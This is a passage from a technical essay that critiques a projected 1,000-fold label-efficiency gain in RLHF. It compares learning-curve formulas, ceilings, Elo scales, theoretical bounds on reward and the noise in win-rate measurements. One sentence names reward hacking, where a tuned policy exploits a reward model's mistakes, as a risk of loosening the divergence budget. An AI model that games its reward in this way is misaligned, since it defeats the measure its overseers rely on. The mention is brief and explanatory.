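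Rounding also affects these estimates, because the paper reports only "fewer than 20K" labels and "more than" a tenfold gain. If the new method had caught up with offline RLHF at 15,000 labels instead of 20,000, the measured gain would be 13 and *r* would be about 2.0. The gain at 200,000 labels would rise to about 190, and the break-even point would fall from 2,800 labels to 1,200. Rounding therefore changes the break-even point much more than it changes *r*, the ratio of the exponents.

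If the two exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10 instead of reaching 1,000, and a million labels with the new method would match 10 million offline labels. The remaining factor of 100 comes entirely from the assumption that, on logarithmic axes, the new method's shortfall will keep falling more than twice as fast as the offline method's.

A ratio of 2.2 is large by the standards of other work on language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design that they replaced. The fitted exponents were 0.093 and 0.067, a ratio of 1.39. That was enough to raise the measured gain in compute from 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested barely changed the exponent. For Chen and colleagues' best variant, the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 implies a ratio of only about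 1.04. Here is what each ratio would do to a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels:

| Where the ratio comes from | *r* | Gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adding layers during training (Chen and colleagues) | 1.04 | 12 |
| Transformer instead of LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.39 | 46 |
| Information-directed exploration (Asghari and colleagues) | 2.2 | 1,000 |

These comparisons are loose, because the first two ratios concern computing power and network design, whereas exploration changes the data the model learns from. There is some reason to expect more from better data, since Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues in which discarding the right training examples made the error fall faster than any power law. Still, replacing the LSTM was one of the biggest advances in language modeling, so a projection that requires a much larger change in the exponent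 needs strong evidence.

Some of that evidence could come from the existing runs. If *r* is 2.2, the gain should be about 3 at the win rate offline RLHF reached with 20,000 labels and 10 at the win rate it reached with 200,000. Both win rates are within the measured range of both methods, so the check needs no extrapolation. A gain of 8 or 9 at the lower win rate would suggest that the exponents are nearly equal, which would make the projected gain much smaller.

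Tuning can affect the curve's exponent as well as its height. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their variants with the settings that suited the standard model, its advantage in the exponent vanished. They conclude that differences in exponents are meaningful only if every method is well tuned. Poor tuning could have the opposite effect here. If the settings for offline RLHF suited small label counts better than large ones, its curve would be too flat and *r* too high.

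### How much better does the model get?

A gain that looks huge when measured horizontally, in labels, can look far less dramatic when measured vertically, in win rate. With *n* labels, the new method performs as well as the comparison method would with G times as many. Multiplying the comparison method's labels by G divides its shortfall by G^b₀. Therefore

new method's shortfall = comparison method's shortfall / G^b₀.

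If b₀ is 0.1, a gain of 1,000 divides the shortfall by 1000^0.1, which is almost exactly 2. So if offline RLHF had a win rate of 90% with a million labels, information-directed exploration would have one of 95%. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the comparison method has a win rate of 0.70:

| Comparison method's exponent b₀ | New method's win rate, 10-fold gain | New method's win rate, 1,000-fold gain |
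|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Raising the win rate against the baseline policy from 90% to 95% is worthwhile, because the judge would prefer the baseline's answer one time in twenty instead of one in ten. If the two tuned policies faced each other, and the Bradley–Terry model held with the same reward gaps on every prompt, the better one would win about 68% of the time. A user would probably notice the difference over many answers, but it seems much smaller than a factor of 1,000 suggests.

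The same formula used in reverse turns modest improvements into very large multipliers. Halving the shortfall is equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by 2^(1/b₀), which is 32 if b₀ is 0.2, about 1,000 if it is 0.1, and about a million if it is 0.05. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) makes the related point that, in its own measurements, when one reference curve is used to convert two losses into amounts of data, only the curve's exponent and limit affect the ratio of those amounts.

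*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* argues for the horizontal measure because a difference in loss gives a misleading impression of the improvement. That is a fair point for a team with a fixed target, which wants to know how many labels it can avoid buying. But a team with a fixed budget has a million labels whichever method it uses, so its gain from switching is the vertical gap. It can get that gap directly from the two win rates, but to calculate it from a multiplier, it also needs the comparison method's exponent.

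## What shape should the curve have?

The formula that Asghari and colleagues fitted assumes that, beyond the measured part of the curve, the win rate keeps climbing toward 1 and the shortfall keeps following a straight line on logarithmic axes. Both assumptions are hard to test at 200,000 labels, but they matter a great deal at a billion. Given the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, other reasonable formulas project a gain of 10, 25 or 8,000 times at a million labels, or give no finite value.

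### The ceiling

A win rate of 1 would mean that the judge is certain to prefer the tuned model's answer on every prompt, which is impossible for some prompts. If a user asks for the capital of France, both models will answer "Paris", and a fair judge will give the two answers even odds. Suppose 10% of the test prompts are like this. A perfect model would win all of the other 90% and half of the 10%, so the highest possible win rate is 0.95.

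The judge can lower the ceiling further. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability of 0.95 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. If no possible answer beats the baseline policy's answer by more than 2.9, the win rate can't exceed 0.95 even without ties, or about 0.90 with ties on a tenth of the prompts.

To allow for this, one can add a third adjustable number, the ceiling *c*:

w(n) = c − (c − 0.5)(n/a)^(−b).

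With *c* = 1, this is the published formula. The trouble is that a curve with a lower ceiling can look just like one without. In the table below, the middle column is an invented offline curve with a ceiling of 0.90. The last column is the best curve with a ceiling of 1, fitted to the first three rows:

| Labels | True curve, ceiling 0.90 | Fitted curve, ceiling 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
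| 20,000 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| 200,000 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| 1 billion | 0.880 | 0.929 |

Up to 200,000 labels, the curves are less than 0.005 apart, a difference that a test on 1,000 prompts could easily miss. If a better method reaches a win rate of 0.91 with a million labels, the fitted curve predicts that offline RLHF would need about 150 million labels to match it. In fact, no number of labels would be enough, so the multiplier is undefined.

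A ceiling set by the prompts or the judge is less of a problem because it is the same for every method, so both curves approach the same level and the multiplier stays finite. A ceiling specific to one method is more serious. Offline RLHF could have such a ceiling if there is a limit to how much a model can learn from the starting model's answers.

### What earlier research found

Researchers have been fitting formulas to learning curves for decades, mostly for classifiers and other models that learn from labelled examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review this work and list fourteen formulas. These four families cover most of the argument:

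| Family | Error after *n* examples | With unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a n^(−b) | falls to zero |
| Power law with offset | a n^(−b) + c | levels off at *c* |
| Exponential with offset | a e^(−bn) + c | levels off at *c*, much sooner |
| Logarithm | c − a log n | falls below zero |

The power law with an offset has the best record. It did best in a study of decision trees and logistic regression and in another of 30 machine-translation settings. Viering and Loog write that the offset "seems a necessity in any challenging real-world setting", because a real learner rarely reaches zero error. The published win-rate formula has no offset.

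Studies disagree about which formula fits best, though. In a study of 121 datasets, at least one formula fitted well on 86. The exponential was best on 64 of those and the power law with an offset on only 13. A smaller study found the logarithm best, but it didn't test the power law with an offset. Viering and Loog distrust the logarithm anyway, because it has no limit and most performance measures do.

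Researchers usually report power laws for large neural networks, sometimes over several orders of magnitude, but many never tried another formula. Viering and Loog find no universal formula and conclude that the power law is only a good candidate.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "best". Mohr and van Rijn distinguish the best-fitting formula, which passes closest to the points already measured, from the best-predicting formula, which comes closest to points further along the curve. The study of 121 datasets scored each formula only on the points used to fit it, so its result concerns fitting. The study of decision trees and logistic regression tested extrapolation, and there the power law with an offset did best overall. Only evidence from extrapolation tests is of much use for a 1,000-fold projection.

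Error bars also fail to account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Repeating every training run shows how noisy the points are and lets us estimate how much that noise could move the fitted curve, but the estimate assumes the formula is right. Mohr and van Rijn point out that with no noise at all, the error bars would shrink to nothing and the prediction could still be wrong. They know of no method that explicitly deals with uncertainty about the formula.

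### Separating the ceiling from the speed

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) estimated the ceiling from large-scale experimental data and found that the estimate depends heavily on the formula used for the curve. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems, using a reward for each correct final answer and no preference labels. Their curves plot the pass rate, which is the share of answers to held-out problems that are correct, against computing time in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

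In their longest run, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate levelled off near 0.65. When they fitted a power law with an offset to only the first half of the run, the estimated ceiling was 1.0 if the fit started at 1,500 GPU-hours and 0.74 if it started at 5,000. So an estimated ceiling of 1 is weak evidence that the real ceiling is near 1.

The formula they preferred is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

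R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

*R* is the pass rate after compute *C*, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to *A*, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. Fitting the sigmoid to the same first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same estimate.

That is a good result, but the search for the sigmoid's ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. The extension also only doubled the computing time, whereas the offline projection multiplies the labels by 5,000.

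The sigmoid is a rearranged form of an older formula, Morgan–Mercer–Flodin, which is one of the fourteen in Viering and Loog's list. In the largest study they review, it was one of two formulas that beat the other four-parameter formulas on larger datasets, provided the curves had enough points. At high compute it behaves almost exactly like a power law with an offset, so its advantage must come from how it fits the earlier part of the curve.

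For a win rate, R₀ is 0.5, and the sigmoid becomes

w(n) = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) / (1 + (n_mid/n)^B).

This version equals exactly 0.5 at zero labels, so a fit can use the early points that have to be left out with the published formula. If *A* is 1 and *n* is large, it turns into the published formula, with n_mid in place of *a* and *B* in place of *b*. If two methods share the same *A* and *B*, the multiplier is the ratio of their midpoints at every win rate.

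Methods can have different ceilings. Khatri and colleagues found that most of the changes they tried mainly affected speed, but a few moved the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the batch size from 768 answers per update to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900. Someone who compared the two batch sizes early would conclude that the smaller was several times more efficient, even though the larger does better in a long enough run.

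Such crossings are common elsewhere. In one comparison that Viering and Loog describe, the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression usually did better with little data, while decision trees usually did better with a lot.

More recent work is less encouraging about finding one formula that always predicts well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems, in one case with some coding problems added. They compared a sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Both fitted the observed part of training, but their accuracy on the later part varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

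### Raw scores or log-odds

One can change the vertical axis instead of the formula, plotting the logarithm of the odds of winning. A win rate of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and 0.95 means 19 to 1. The logarithm of the odds has no upper limit, so a straight line on this axis never reaches an impossible value. Elo ratings in chess use this scale, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of 10 to 1.

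Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested whether Elo extrapolates better than a raw score. They trained agents from scratch on two single-player video games, the shooter Starpilot and Craftax, where the agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. To get Elo ratings from single-player games, they ran every agent on the same 1,024 reserved levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the win rates.

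The researchers fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of training compute and extended it 10 and 100 times beyond the fitted range:

| Game | Error at 10 times the compute | Error at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 41 points too high | 80 points too high |
| Craftax | 45 points too low | 81 points too high |

An error of 80 points means that the predicted agent would beat the real one about 61% of the time, which is close for such a long extrapolation. Extrapolating from raw scores worked much worse in both games, and in Craftax a straight line didn't fit even the existing points.

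The same error looks larger when measured in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points, so an 80-point shortfall is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The agents did only as well as the line predicted for less than half the compute they used. Some of the shortfall may come from their training settings, which the researchers also chose by extrapolation.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains why raw scores are so uneven. A Starpilot agent has to learn to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10, but needs little extra skill to score 15 or 20, so its score can jump while it learns at a steady pace. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the paper found that the ratio of failures to successes was a smoother measure and fell roughly as a power law.

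For a win rate, the equivalent measure is the shortfall divided by the win rate. When the win rate is near 100%, the division changes little, so a power law in this ratio is almost a power law in the shortfall. A straight line in Elo is equivalent to a power law in the ratio. The video-game results therefore lend some support to the published formula, though they come from agents trained from scratch and plot compute instead of labels on the horizontal axis.

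Hilton and colleagues measured skill in Dota 2, a competitive game, with a rating similar to Elo, and found that the curve departed from the expected line at the highest levels. They suspected a ceiling but had too few strong agents to estimate it.

Switching to Elo doesn't remove a ceiling that comes from ties. If the win rate can't exceed 0.95, the policy can't be rated more than 511 points above the baseline. Zheng and colleagues compared every agent with all the others, so strong agents also met opponents close to their own level. A preference experiment could similarly have the judge compare the policy trained on 200,000 labels with the one trained on 100,000. The drawback, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that a rating only has meaning relative to the other agents, so it doesn't show how good the answers are.

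### A limit on what labels can buy

All these formulas describe data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead ask what is the most reward any method could get from a given number of comparisons.

Their model is simple. Imagine a huge pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone picks *M* pairs of answers without knowing anything about the rewards, and a judge compares each pair. Then a prompt arrives, for which each answer in the pool is relevant with probability *p*. The policy picks one of the relevant answers, using what it knows from the comparisons. Its gain is the expected reward of that answer minus the average reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that

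gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

*K* is the divergence budget, a limit on how far the tuned policy may move from the starting policy. Divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the tuned and starting policies give to the same answer, averaged over the tuned policy's answers. It is zero if the policies are identical and about 3.6 if the tuned policy takes the best of 100 answers from the starting policy.

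The part of the bound that depends on labels has a short proof. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so on average they are no better than a blind choice. At best, it can find the best relevant answer among those the judge has seen, of which there are about 2*pM*. The average reward of the best of *N* draws from a bell curve grows very slowly:

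| Draws | Average best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

For large *N*, this is close to √(2 ln N), which is where the square root and the logarithm come from. Similarly, a policy with divergence budget *K* can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers from the starting policy, so its gain is at most σ√(2K).

No method can beat the bound within this model. A simple method takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair, and later picks the highest-ranked answer that is relevant to the prompt. Its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when *K* and *M* are large, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of *M*. Noisy labels have little effect on this result, as long as there are enough of them to rank the answers by how often each one wins.

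The bound also implies that the budget *K* should grow in step with the logarithm of *pM*, or by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in labels. A larger budget risks reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. A smaller one limits the bound. If *K* is fixed at 8 and *p* is 0.01, for example, the bound stops rising after about 150,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues' drift penalty sets no fixed budget, because its reference point moves with the policy.

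Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted shape. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the largest set covered 1,000 prompts. They used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 ready-made answers to each of 128 new prompts, rather than to tune a policy, and scored the picks with the judge. For each number of comparisons, they varied how many answers the small model chose from and recorded the highest average reward gain.

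With the smallest model and noiseless labels, they fitted four curves to ten such results. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for:

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The last two are clearly wrong. The first two are practically tied, and a statistical test found no difference between them. With noisy labels, which are closer to what human raters produce, log M was slightly ahead for this model, at 0.954 against 0.951. For both larger reward models, the tests on noiseless labels favored the square root over log M, although the 4-billion-parameter model's scores were still close under one of the two selection methods, at 0.970 against 0.963.

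Curves that nearly tie at 300,000 comparisons can differ greatly at larger numbers. If the log M and square-root curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square-root curve needs about 23 billion comparisons to reach the reward that the log M curve reaches at a billion.

### Where the bound and the published formula disagree

The two leading curves in that test give the win rate different shapes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the reward gap *d* is large, the win rate's shortfall from 100% is about e^(−d). If the gap grows like *b* ln n, where n is the number of labels, the shortfall is proportional to n^(−b), which is the power law that Asghari and colleagues fitted. Each tenfold increase in labels then removes the same share of the shortfall. If the gap grows like *c*√(ln n), the shortfall falls more slowly than any power law. With *c* = 1, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000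 removes 30% of the shortfall, but going from a billion to ten billion removes only 22%.

So if the bound describes offline RLHF, the published offline curve is too optimistic at very large label counts. But reward translates only approximately to win rate, because a win rate is an average over prompts. Suppose the shortfall on each prompt follows its own power law, some steep and some shallow. As labels increase, the steep ones soon contribute almost nothing to the average shortfall and the shallow ones dominate it, so the overall curve bends on log-log axes even though each prompt's curve is straight.

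The square root also depends on rewards following a bell curve. If the upper tail thinned out exponentially instead, high rewards would be more common, the best of *N* draws would grow like ln N, and the power law would return. If rewards had a maximum, the curve would have a ceiling. Aouad and colleagues looked at the rewards of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. That counts slightly against the power law, but four prompts is a very small sample.

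The choice of shape has a large effect on the multiplier. Each row of this table starts from the same result, a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, and extends it to a million. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates:

| Assumption about the curves | Offline labels needed | Gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall lines are parallel | 10 million | 10 |
| Both reward gaps follow *c*√(ln n) | 25 million | 25 |
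| Published fit | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Published fit, but the offline curve bends | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Offline ceiling is too low | no number is enough | undefined |

In the second row, each method has its own *c*. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels fixes the ratio between the two values, so the logarithm of the offline labels needed is always 1.23 times the logarithm of the new method's labels. The projected gain in this row is only 25-fold because both curves start from a reward gap of zero at one label, which leaves them little room to diverge. The square root isn't the cause, since the gain would be the same if both gaps grew like *c* ln n. Starting both curves at zero makes some sense because both methods start from the same policy, but nobody expects either formula to hold at one label.

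The fourth row keeps the published curve for information-directed exploration. The offline reward gap matches the published fit at 20,000 and 200,000 labels, but then grows with the square root of the logarithm. Offline learning therefore needs more labels to reach the same win rate, and the gain rises to 8,000. If only the information-directed exploration curve were bent this way, the gain would fall to about 760, a much smaller change, because that curve is extrapolated only fivefold beyond its data.

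The theory gives a reason to bend one curve and not the other. The bound assumes that pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. Offline RLHF roughly meets this assumption, but information-directed exploration uses earlier labels to choose the next pair, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

A knockout tournament shows how much such a choice can help. If each winner meets a new opponent, 1,000 noiseless comparisons are enough to find the best of 1,001 answers. The method that nearly reaches the bound compares every pair, which takes 990 comparisons for 45 answers. Ranking 1,001 answers that way would take about 500,000 comparisons, 500 times as many as the tournament. The tournament's advantage grows with the number of answers, much as the projected gain grows with the number of labels.

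Even a tournament would stay within the bound if the answers were independent draws from the same pool, because 1,000 comparisons can involve at most 2,000 answers. Online methods also benefit from a pool that gets better as the policy improves, which the model leaves out. The pool's rate of improvement would determine the shape of the exploring method's curve, and neither the bound nor the published fit predicts that rate.

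## How far off can an extended curve be?

A fitted curve can pass within 0.01 or 0.02 of every measured win rate and still be off several-fold on the number of labels needed to reach a given win rate. Win-rate curves are flat, so a small error in win rate corresponds to a large error in the number of labels. Extending the curve makes this worse, because the curve flattens further and any error in its slope has a larger effect farther out.

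### From points to labels

In the formula that Asghari and colleagues fitted, the shortfall 1 − w is proportional to n^(−b). A 1% increase in labels therefore cuts the shortfall by about *b* percent. In calculus notation,

d(1 − w) / (1 − w) = −b d(ln n).

A rise in *w* is an equal fall in 1 − w, so

d(ln n) = dw / (b(1 − w)).

The left side is the error in the logarithm of the label count, so raising *e* to that power gives the factor by which the label count is off. With b = 0.1 and w = 0.8, an error of one point in the win rate gives 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.5, and e^0.5 is 1.65. An error of three points gives e^1.5, or about 4.5. The equation treats the curve as straight across the error, so it is only approximate for larger errors. For the three-point error, the exact factor is 5.1 if the win rate is too high and 4.0 if it is too low.

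Here is what a one-point error does at other places on the curve:

| Exponent *b* | Win rate 0.7 | Win rate 0.8 | Win rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.65 |

Only the product of the exponent and the shortfall matters, so halving either has the same effect. Multipliers are therefore hard to estimate for strong models, which have a small shortfall, and for slow-learning comparison methods, which have a small exponent. These are the cases where people most want to know them.

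### How noisy is a win rate?

For 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate w is at most √(w(1 − w)/1000). This limit is highest at w = 0.5, where it is 1.6 points, and falls to 1.3 points at w = 0.8. The actual standard error is usually lower. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this formula is meant for scores of 0 or 1 and gives error bars that are too wide for fractional scores, such as preference probabilities.

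Even a standard error of one point is large, though, because a 95% range extends about two standard errors each way. With b = 0.1 and w = 0.8, two points correspond to a 2.7-fold difference in the number of labels.

When two methods answer the same prompts, some of the noise in the difference between their win rates cancels, because a prompt that is easy for one policy to win is probably easy for the other. If each win rate has a standard error of one point and the scores are uncorrelated across prompts, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. This falls to 1 point with a correlation of 0.5, and to less than half a point with a correlation of 0.9. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is possible.

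Reusing prompts can also hide error. If every point on a learning curve comes from the same 1,000 prompts, an unusual set of prompts pushes many of the points in the same direction, and the curve still looks smooth. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this hidden error data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. A training curve shows only prediction noise. For win rates, data noise probably tilts the curve as well as shifting it. At zero labels every prompt gives exactly 0.5, so the choice of prompts makes no difference until the policy moves away from the baseline.

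Asghari and colleagues removed one source of noise by always picking the most likely token during testing, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the total error. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging many sampled answers to each question brings the variance per question down to 1/12, while always taking the likelier answer gives a variance of 1/4, which repetition can't reduce.

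Training is noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated the same fine-tuning run, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the training data. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for sampling test questions would suggest. The project didn't use win rates, so this ratio may not apply here. If it does, a sampling error of one point and a seed error of two points combine to 2.2 points, or a factor of about 3 in labels at b = 0.1 and w = 0.8. Averaging four runs would halve the seed error and reduce the factor to about 2.

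Changing the seed while keeping the same prompts doesn't reveal data noise, as Wang notes, so a team needs to estimate both seed noise and data noise. It can reduce both with little extra work. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same checkpoint were tested on the same 500 programming tasks. A paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A team with a preference simulator can also use more test prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be at most 0.5 points.

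### A small error in the exponent

Noise at individual points also affects the fitted exponent, which does more damage over a long extension. Suppose that the win rate of offline RLHF at 200,000 labels is exactly right, and so is the win rate projected for information-directed exploration at a million. Only the offline exponent b₀ is in doubt. The number of offline labels needed to reach the projected win rate is then

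m = 200,000 × (shortfall at 200,000 / target shortfall)^(1/b₀).

In the published projection, *m* is a billion, so the factor after the multiplication sign is 5,000. If the true exponent is *k* times the fitted one, that factor becomes 5,000^(1/k). This change doesn't depend on b₀, which nobody outside the team knows.

| True offline exponent, relative to the fit | Offline labels needed | Gain at 1 million labels |
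|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 8.4 billion | 8,400 |
| 10% lower | 2.6 billion | 2,600 |
| as fitted | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 10% higher | 460 million | 460 |
| 20% higher | 240 million | 240 |

An error of 10% in the exponent is easy to make. For example, an invented offline curve might have an exponent of 0.1 and a win rate of 0.75 at 200,000 labels. If the win rate is measured at 2,000 and 200,000 labels, with an independent standard error of one percentage point each time, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.010, or 10%. Adding three measurements in between, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, only reduces it to 9%, because the two end points largely determine the slope. With an exponent of 0.05, the same noise in the two end points would give an error of 22%.

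The measurement at 200,000 labels is also uncertain, and an error there moves both the starting point of the extension and its slope. In the two-point example, counting both effects, one standard error changes the projected gain by a factor of about 3.4. A projected gain of 1,000 could then be anywhere from roughly 290 to 3,400, and a 95% range would be much wider. Shared prompts would narrow these ranges somewhat.

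Extending the information-directed exploration curve can also cause a large error, even though that extension covers only a factor of five. On the same invented offline curve, a billion labels corresponds to a win rate of 0.89. If information-directed exploration came in one point below its projection at a million labels, the matching number of offline labels would fall by a factor of about 2.5. The offline curve is flattest in this range, so a small error in win rate becomes a large error in the number of labels.

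All of this assumes that the formula is right and only the numbers in it are wrong.

### What happened when researchers checked

The best test of this kind of forecast comes from older work on computer vision. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) tests how well a small dataset can predict the amount of data needed to reach a target score. It fits four families of three-parameter curves (a power law, a logarithm, an arctangent and what it calls an algebraic root), then compares their predictions with the results of models trained on more of the data.

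One of their examples uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Reaching an accuracy of 67% took about 900,000 images. When the four curves were fitted to results from up to 600,000 images, about half of the collection, their accuracy predictions for 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points. Their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000, even though 900,000 is only one and a half times 600,000. When the curves were fitted to results from up to 125,000 images, about a tenth of the collection, they diverged widely.

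A curve that predicts accuracy well can still badly misestimate how much data is needed. When extrapolating from a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent had a typical error of 3 points in predicting accuracy at larger sizes, compared with 24 for the power law. But when Lucas and colleagues used the arctangent to estimate how many images they needed to reach the 67% target, the result was about 4.5 million, five times as many as necessary. The arctangent levels off early, so near its top a small error in accuracy becomes a very large error in the number of images.

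The power law usually erred in the other direction. It was too optimistic about how fast the score would rise and so asked for too little data. Lucas and colleagues simulated a team that starts with a tenth of ImageNet, collects what the curve recommends, retrains, refits the curve and repeats. They tried many target accuracies and recorded the worst case:

| Rounds of collection allowed | Power law: share of the needed data collected | With a correction |
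|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.07 |

Collecting data in rounds helps because each refit uses points closer to the target. The correction aims for a score above the real target, by a margin chosen so that a team would always have collected enough data on another dataset, CIFAR-10. It works well over several rounds but can greatly overestimate the data needed in a single round. On one task, mapping a road scene from above, the power law alone estimated 58% of the required data, while the corrected estimate was more than 20 times the required amount.

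If the offline curve has this optimistic bias, it underestimates the labels that offline RLHF needs, so the data-efficiency multiplier comes out too low. The same bias in the new method's curve would make the multiplier too high. The offline curve is extended much further, so the first effect could well be larger, but the vision results aren't enough to tell. The power law in the vision work also had a free ceiling, unlike the published win-rate formula.

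A team that is buying labels can rely less on a long extrapolation by buying them in rounds. It can buy 20,000, refit the curve, and then decide whether to buy another 50,000. Rounds don't help much with a claim about a billion offline labels, since nobody plans to collect that many.

In a follow-up, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution. They drew random samples, with repetition, from the measured points of the learning curve, fitted a curve to each sample, and used each curve to estimate how much data was needed. The spread of these estimates shows how uncertain the requirement is, so a team can weigh the cost of more data against the cost of missing its target. In the paper's example, each image costs $1 and failure costs $1 million, so with one round of collection left, it pays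 to keep buying images until an extra one lowers the chance of failure by less than one in a million. Across their tasks, the method roughly halved the chance of missing the target.

The same resampling would give a range for a projected multiplier without new training runs. The range would be too narrow, because every resampled curve uses the same formula and every point uses the same test prompts.

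Forecasts sometimes do better than this. In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on four collections of text, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They fitted curves to results from 1% to 10% of the data and predicted accuracy at 55% to 100% of it. Combining three formulas gave an average error of about 0.9 points, which is impressively small for an extension of up to ten times. Giving more weight to the larger training sets usually helped, and in one test it cut the error of an inverse power law from 0.8 points to 0.4. But these errors are in accuracy, and on a win-rate curve with b = 0.1 and w = 0.8, an error of 0.9 points would still put the estimated number of labels off by a factor of nearly 1.6.

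Longer extensions can also succeed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open research series Delphi, reports a prediction registered in advance for the series' largest training run. The prediction came within 0.2% of the final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run. But loss on ordinary text is easier to predict than a win rate, because it averages over a huge number of words and needs no judge.

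### Curves that fit equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) also used the Delphi runs in *Ambiguous Fits*, with less reassuring results. They asked how differently two curves can extrapolate when both fit the data about equally well. They scored each curve by its misfit, a total penalty for missing the data points, and looked at all the curves whose misfit was close to the lowest possible.

Their clearest example uses synthetic data. They generated ten losses at different amounts of compute, with 2% noise, and fitted a power law with a floor:

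L = E + A C^(−α),

where *C* is compute and *E* is the loss that remains with unlimited compute. Two fits had misfits within 1% of the best possible and were nearly indistinguishable over the data. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

The two fits can agree on the data because a curve that approaches a high floor quickly looks much like one that approaches a low floor slowly. Win-rate curves with different ceilings can agree for the same reason. The researchers chose data that would cause this problem, so 74.6 is an example of what can happen, not a typical value.

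Mlodozeniec and Frei found similar gaps in real data. They took four published sets of language-model training runs, including Delphi, and fitted a common five-parameter formula for loss as a function of model size and amount of text. The standard procedure starts a local search from thousands of initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other fits that were at least as good. At 300 times the largest compute used in the fits, these alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The true ranges are at least this wide, and may be wider because the extremes were also found by local search, which could have missed worse ones.

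Part of this gap comes from a poor search for the best fit. The standard procedure's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, which leaves room for many other fits. The success of the Delphi forecast is compatible with this, because one way of fitting small runs led to the right answer while other fits to runs from the same series would have predicted something quite different.

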